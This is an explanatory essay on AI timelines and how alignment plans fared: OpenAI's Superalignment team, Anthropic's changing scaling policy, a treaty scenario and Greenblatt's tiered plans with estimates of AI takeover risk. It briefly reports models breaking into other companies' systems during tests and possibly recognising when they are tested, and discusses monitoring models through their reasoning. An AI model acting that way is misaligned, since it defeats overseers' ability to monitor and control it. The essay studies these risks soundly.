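Every laboratory in this example makes the same planning error, and nearly four in five miss their own date. But with five laboratories, the first result usually arrives earlier than any of them planned. This advantage shrinks if something delays all the laboratories together, such as a chip shortage or a flaw in a shared method. In the extreme case, where all delays are shared, the first result would also take 18 months.

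Resources can also move from a delayed project to another. After an early test in August suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where its researchers could run it. The following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models for one type of training fell by 59%, but the amount for other models rose by 17%, which OpenAI says made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's research continued despite the delay to Astra, though the work on other models may have been less useful.

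The total effort put into AI can also grow. AI companies that show good results attract customers and investors, then spend much of the money on computing power for the next model. A road authority, by contrast, usually gets a fixed budget, and finishing one road does not bring it money for five more. A forecaster who assumes that AI spending will stay at last year's level could underestimate the field's progress, even if they correctly predict that every data centre will open late.

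AI has also often progressed faster than expected. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI has mastered within months some tests designed to be hard for years. Altman said in December 2026 that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics that year (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026)). Altman has an interest in impressing people, but the *AI 2027* group's model shows that even forecasters who follow AI closely can be much too cautious.

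None of this proves that AI will arrive early. There are better arguments for slower progress than the lateness of projects, and most of them concern bottlenecks. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. When a share f of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would be no more than 1.7 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power for experiments may become another limit.

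In 2025, FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters thought, partly because of this kind of problem. It also expected companies to spend effort on commercial products instead of research, and governments to intervene. FutureSearch (2025), a review six months after the scenario appeared, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what was holding coding agents back: "Actually making it work." By April 2026, FutureSearch still considered the obstacles real but had moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

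METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. In the coding example, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would already be the most that faster coding alone could produce, so AI must be helping with other parts of research too, or coding must take up more than 40% of the work. Bottlenecks could still appear later. Brendan Halstead of the *AI 2027* group suggested in August that difficulty getting AI to reason reliably and do what its users intend might hold back automated coding even as AI's technical skill improves.

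People who have seen the new evidence still disagree about the dates. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people are overreacting to one report. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, assuming that nobody acts to slow development.

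## What AI safety plans assumed and what happened to them

The *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI able to replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the work of making such AI safe has to be done by about then. Much of that work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Several alignment plans date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old enough to compare with what happened.

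### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Existing alignment methods relied on people judging an AI system's work, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to do this for a system far smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike wrote that this was probably more than humanity had used for alignment research in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

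The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do the rest of the research. To train it on tasks too hard for people to judge, they would use other AI systems to help with the judging. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether these checks caught them. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that it might fail. It also said that a solution would need evidence that convinced other researchers, which is a stricter test than most research plans include.

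The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to the promised amount. Half a dozen anonymous sources told him that the team got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike also said publicly that his team had struggled for computing power.

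One of the sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI grew. The table shows the team's share if that total tripled every year.

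| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The first assumption to fail was that OpenAI's leaders would keep giving scarce chips to long-term research while other teams wanted them too. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

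The team hardly got to test its technical assumptions. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, but the team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Those ideas might have failed too, and the way the team ended doesn't show whether they would have worked.

OpenAI was roughly right about when it would need the solution it had pledged to find, but it closed the team with 38 months of the four years left. The four years end in July 2027. By its own measure, OpenAI already has an AI research intern, and *AI 2027* forecasts far more capable AI researchers that same year.

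### The plan in 2024

Many researchers outside OpenAI were working from a different plan. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, describes that plan as its writer understood it in 2024 and compares it with what happened. The criticism comes from a supporter of the plan, who had helped propose the company commitments it relied on. One reader replied that only one circle of researchers had held this plan.

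The plan had three parts. The first was to buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to pause if their models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. The second was to get useful research from AI while it was capable enough to double or triple researchers' productivity but still weak enough for improvised safety methods to work. The third was to use that help to find technical and political solutions. Researchers had put the least effort into this part, and many hoped to work it out as they went.

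| Part of the plan | Main assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | Companies will promise to pause and keep the promise | Anthropic, which had made the strictest promise, withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Get useful work from AI | Improvised safety methods will work for long enough | They worked better than many expected, with some serious failures later in 2026 |
| Turn the work into solutions | Researchers can describe the problems clearly enough for AI to help | It worked on some well-defined tasks, but the hard problems remain open |

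The plan's attempt to buy time went worst. Most companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many of those policies did not mention withdrawing a model. The writer thinks xAI has plausibly already violated its own policy. The American administration that took office in 2025 opposed much of the regulation the plan's supporters wanted. AI also progressed quickly, which left less time for everything else.

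The plan's fallback was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety. This looks more realistic than it did in 2024, when many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer rivals. But the lead is small. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and 6 to 12 months separate American and Chinese models. The fallback has also concentrated the field's talent. The writer estimates that most of it, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic, so a mistaken belief there could misdirect much of the world's safety research. Some readers thought this estimate was exaggerated, especially for policy work.

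Getting useful work from AI went better than many had feared. The third part of *Have we already lost?* reports that models were still bad at acting covertly and that their written reasoning was honest enough to help people monitor them. As of April, the writer had seen no model with coherent goals of its own and no deliberate attempt to sabotage a company's work. That assessment now looks a little too optimistic, because models have since broken into other companies' systems during tests, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still considered it very unlikely that the company's models had severe undetected misalignment, but it acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

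AI has helped with safety ahead of schedule at least once. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside testers it pays for this. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an automated system met the goal on 6 October, after 229 days instead of 316, or 28% less time than planned. However, Anthropic both set the goal and graded the result. The task also suits automation unusually well, because it is clear whether an attack got past the filter.

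No such score exists for whether a superintelligent system would be safe. The more ambitious attempts to answer that question, including much of the work on reverse-engineering AI models' internals, had not produced major results by April. The writer found some consolation in the speed of AI progress, because politicians and the public take concrete dangers more seriously than abstract ones.

### One company's promise to pause

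Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company in stages and set the stopping rule in advance. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

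The table lists the main changes since then, most of them from the history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is below the threshold, and tests every six months instead of every three |
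| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into force |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ends the unilateral promise to pause, and adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |

The policy changed what companies do. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters, which it put into use with other safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish such frameworks. The early breaches were minor. For example, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests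 three days late.

Anthropic gave several reasons for ending the promise. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and the highest levels of security were probably beyond any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

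Kaplan's argument is coherent, since a pause by the most careful company might let less careful ones set the pace. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional on its competitors from the start if that was what it meant. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and in a second post advises readers to treat version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

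The timing does not help Anthropic's case. On 10 February it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it withdrew the promise that would have applied. In a clinical trial, a change so close to the result would look suspicious. Unlike most researchers who switch outcomes, though, Anthropic announced and explained the change.

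Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises that, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the most worrying case and a rather likely one.

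It is also hard to tell when a model counts as highly capable. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to determine whether the company has met this test, because its interval includes values below and above 2. The comparison is also imprecise because METR looked at benchmark scores, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

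On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable but that developers need to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. In February, Kaplan had said that stopping wouldn't help anyone, although a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the original policy. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not penalize the company for its caution, at least that morning.

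Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

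### Nine wrong predictions in a puzzle game

Companies can abandon a plan because incentives change. A small exercise with alignment researchers suggests that people may also misjudge their plans when they gain nothing by doing so. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, a post by someone who runs planning workshops, describes sessions with the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally solve its levels by trial and error, but participants had to write a complete plan before making a move and give the probability that each step would work.

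Three junior alignment researchers, working separately, each studied a level and concluded that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and the plan based on it failed. They then chose another doubtful assumption, again gave it about 70%, and failed again. After three rounds each, they had made nine predictions, nearly all at about 70%, and all nine were wrong.

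If the 70% figures had been accurate and the attempts independent, nine failures in a row would have had a chance of about

0.3^9 ≈ 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. But someone who misunderstands a level will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt. Counting each person only once gives 0.3^3, or about 3%, which is suggestive but no longer overwhelming.

Several researchers said that they would not normally have believed the assumption, but that the level was unsolvable without it. That is a reason to act as if the assumption were true, but a poor reason to think it probable. There is some excuse for this reasoning in a puzzle, where a solution is guaranteed, unlike in alignment research, so ruling out one idea makes the others more likely. Suppose a player gives the assumption a 10% chance, ideas that she has since ruled out 50%, and something she has not thought of 40%. The assumption's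 chance should then rise to 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. To reach 70%, she would have to nearly ignore the possibility that the solution is something she has not thought of.

A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given himself a suitably low chance of success. A third made three attempts, giving himself about a 50% chance each time, and got something wrong in all three. At those odds, the chance of three failures is about 1 in 8, so his estimates may have been reasonable, but the kinds of mistakes he made shook him.

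These were informal workshop sessions with a handful of people and no control group, so they can't show how common the error is among alignment researchers or whether experience corrects it. Puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, which makes them harder than ordinary planning in one way. But they are much clearer than research, and players find out at once whether they were right, while a researcher with a mistaken assumption about superintelligence might not find out for years.

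### A detailed plan for the world

One response to failed plans is to write a better, more complete plan. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

The two governments do not trust each other, so the plan starts with computer chips, which inspectors can count. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on both scenarios, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments take joint control of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, keep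 these systems in secure data centres, and have them work on alignment.

The group expects the agreement to fall apart eventually, so it does not want to go more slowly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran into trouble in 2023 and expired in 2026. The group also estimates that a country could turn the hidden 1.5% of chips into a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make secret projects easier.

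Critics doubt nearly every step of Plan A. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought that too many unlikely things have to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was still the best available. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is far more pessimistic about alignment, expects people working with AI to settle on wrong answers, but thinks the attempt might at least produce evidence that persuades governments to shut development down. Others argue that superintelligence is not close enough, or would not be powerful enough, to justify the plan's costs.

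A plan that depends on a long chain of conditions is less risky if meeting only some of them is still useful. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, argues that inspections and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. By contrast, a plan that depends on solving alignment gains little if the problem is only half solved.

The dates are a more serious problem. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new government acts in 2029. Four months after publishing it, the same group concluded that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Governments could start earlier, but the inspection technology alone needs another one to two years. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, had suggested removing the dates so that readers would concentrate on the details. This would have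 avoided an embarrassing comparison with the later forecast, but it wouldn't have given anyone more time.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives plans for different levels of cooperation, from a world that takes the danger very seriously to one that almost ignores it.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
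| A | Governments cooperate internationally | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power and little support |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E, and he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. Recent events fit the plans in the lower half of the table. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended up in roughly the position of Plan D, and Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the minimum in Plan C.

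His own estimates also give a reason to work on political will instead. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 points. A technical advance that cut the risk under Plan D by 5 points would reduce the overall risk by about as much if Plan D had about a 14% chance of being followed. Which is the better use of effort depends on how hard each would be to achieve, and nobody has measured that. The risk figures are also one researcher's judgement, so the calculation only helps clarify what the disagreement is about.

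Political will can change faster than the technical work that depends on it. Anthropic ended its promise to pause in February, then delayed a model in November. A team that prepared only for Plan A would have no usable plan without a treaty, but preparing only for Plan D could waste an unexpected chance to slow down.

### Independent routes

Another proposal is to pursue several routes to safety that would not all fail for the same reason, since only one needs to succeed. If three independent approaches each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%.

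Google's 2025 safety plan makes some allowance for training to fail. The company tries to train models that do not pursue harmful goals, and separately tries to limit the damage if a model pursues them anyway. In assumption-based planning, the second effort is a hedge.

A shared condition can cancel the advantage of trying several approaches. If all three need an extra six months, and there is only a 50% chance of getting them, the 78% chance that at least one works falls to 39%. Safety methods often depend on the same conditions, such as the cooperation of the companies or the honesty of the models during tests.

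The field is also short of people. If splitting it three ways reduced each approach's chance of success from 40% to 15%, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 39%, roughly the same as pursuing a single approach. Some approaches also need access to the most advanced models, which few people outside the leading companies have. That is a practical argument for the concentration at Anthropic that the 2024 retrospective raised as a concern.

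### Short feedback cycles

Researchers can also plan less far ahead and correct themselves more often. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took roughly this position when Leike resigned, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with less emphasis on theories about distant systems. Anthropic's search for ways around its own filters shows how well this can work, because the company could compare its results with those of outside testers within months.

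But success on today's models may not carry over to superintelligence. The puzzle post warns that researchers can make steady, measurable progress in a direction that does not matter, as in a game where a player improves by 10 units at a time and then meets an opponent that requires 100. Some of the quickest feedback comes from work that makes AI more capable, which leaves less time for the remaining work.

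Even a good test may be too slow, as Anthropic's biological studies were. A test also has to come before the harm. Later planners can learn from a railway that opens late, but there might be no second attempt after an AI system escapes human control.

### When safety work is late and capabilities are not

Each of these approaches can run late, and a delay does more harm in safety research than in most projects because the deadline depends on other people. If alignment research and AI capabilities both took twice as long as planned, their order would stay the same, but a safety team has to be ready when the first AI company succeeds, whatever the team's own schedule.

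In the earlier example, five laboratories race to the same result. Suppose safety projects start at the same time and have the same distribution of delays, with each delay independent of the others.

| Safety work needed | Chance that it is ready before the first laboratory succeeds |
|---|---|
| One project | 17% |
| Any one of five projects, with the result shared | 50% |
| All five projects, one for each laboratory | 0.4% |

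The first figure is one in six because the safety project has to finish first among six equally fast competitors. The safety work is usually late even though nobody in the example plans worse than anyone else. The third row is too strict if the slower laboratories can use the extra time before their own systems are ready. Judging by the second row, publishing safety methods and getting rivals to use them may be worth more than speeding up any single project.

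The actual situation could be better if safety work is easier than building the AI, or if researchers started it earlier. It could also be worse, because OpenAI's 2023 plan and the 2024 plan both relied on capable AI to do much of the research, so the most important part could begin only when little time was left.

Slowing down helps only to the extent that it delays the date when any developer first reaches a given level of capability. If Anthropic would have been first, its six-week delay could give everyone up to six more weeks, but less if a rival is just behind. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. In that case, late safety work would postpone the training of that one model instead of being finished too late for it.
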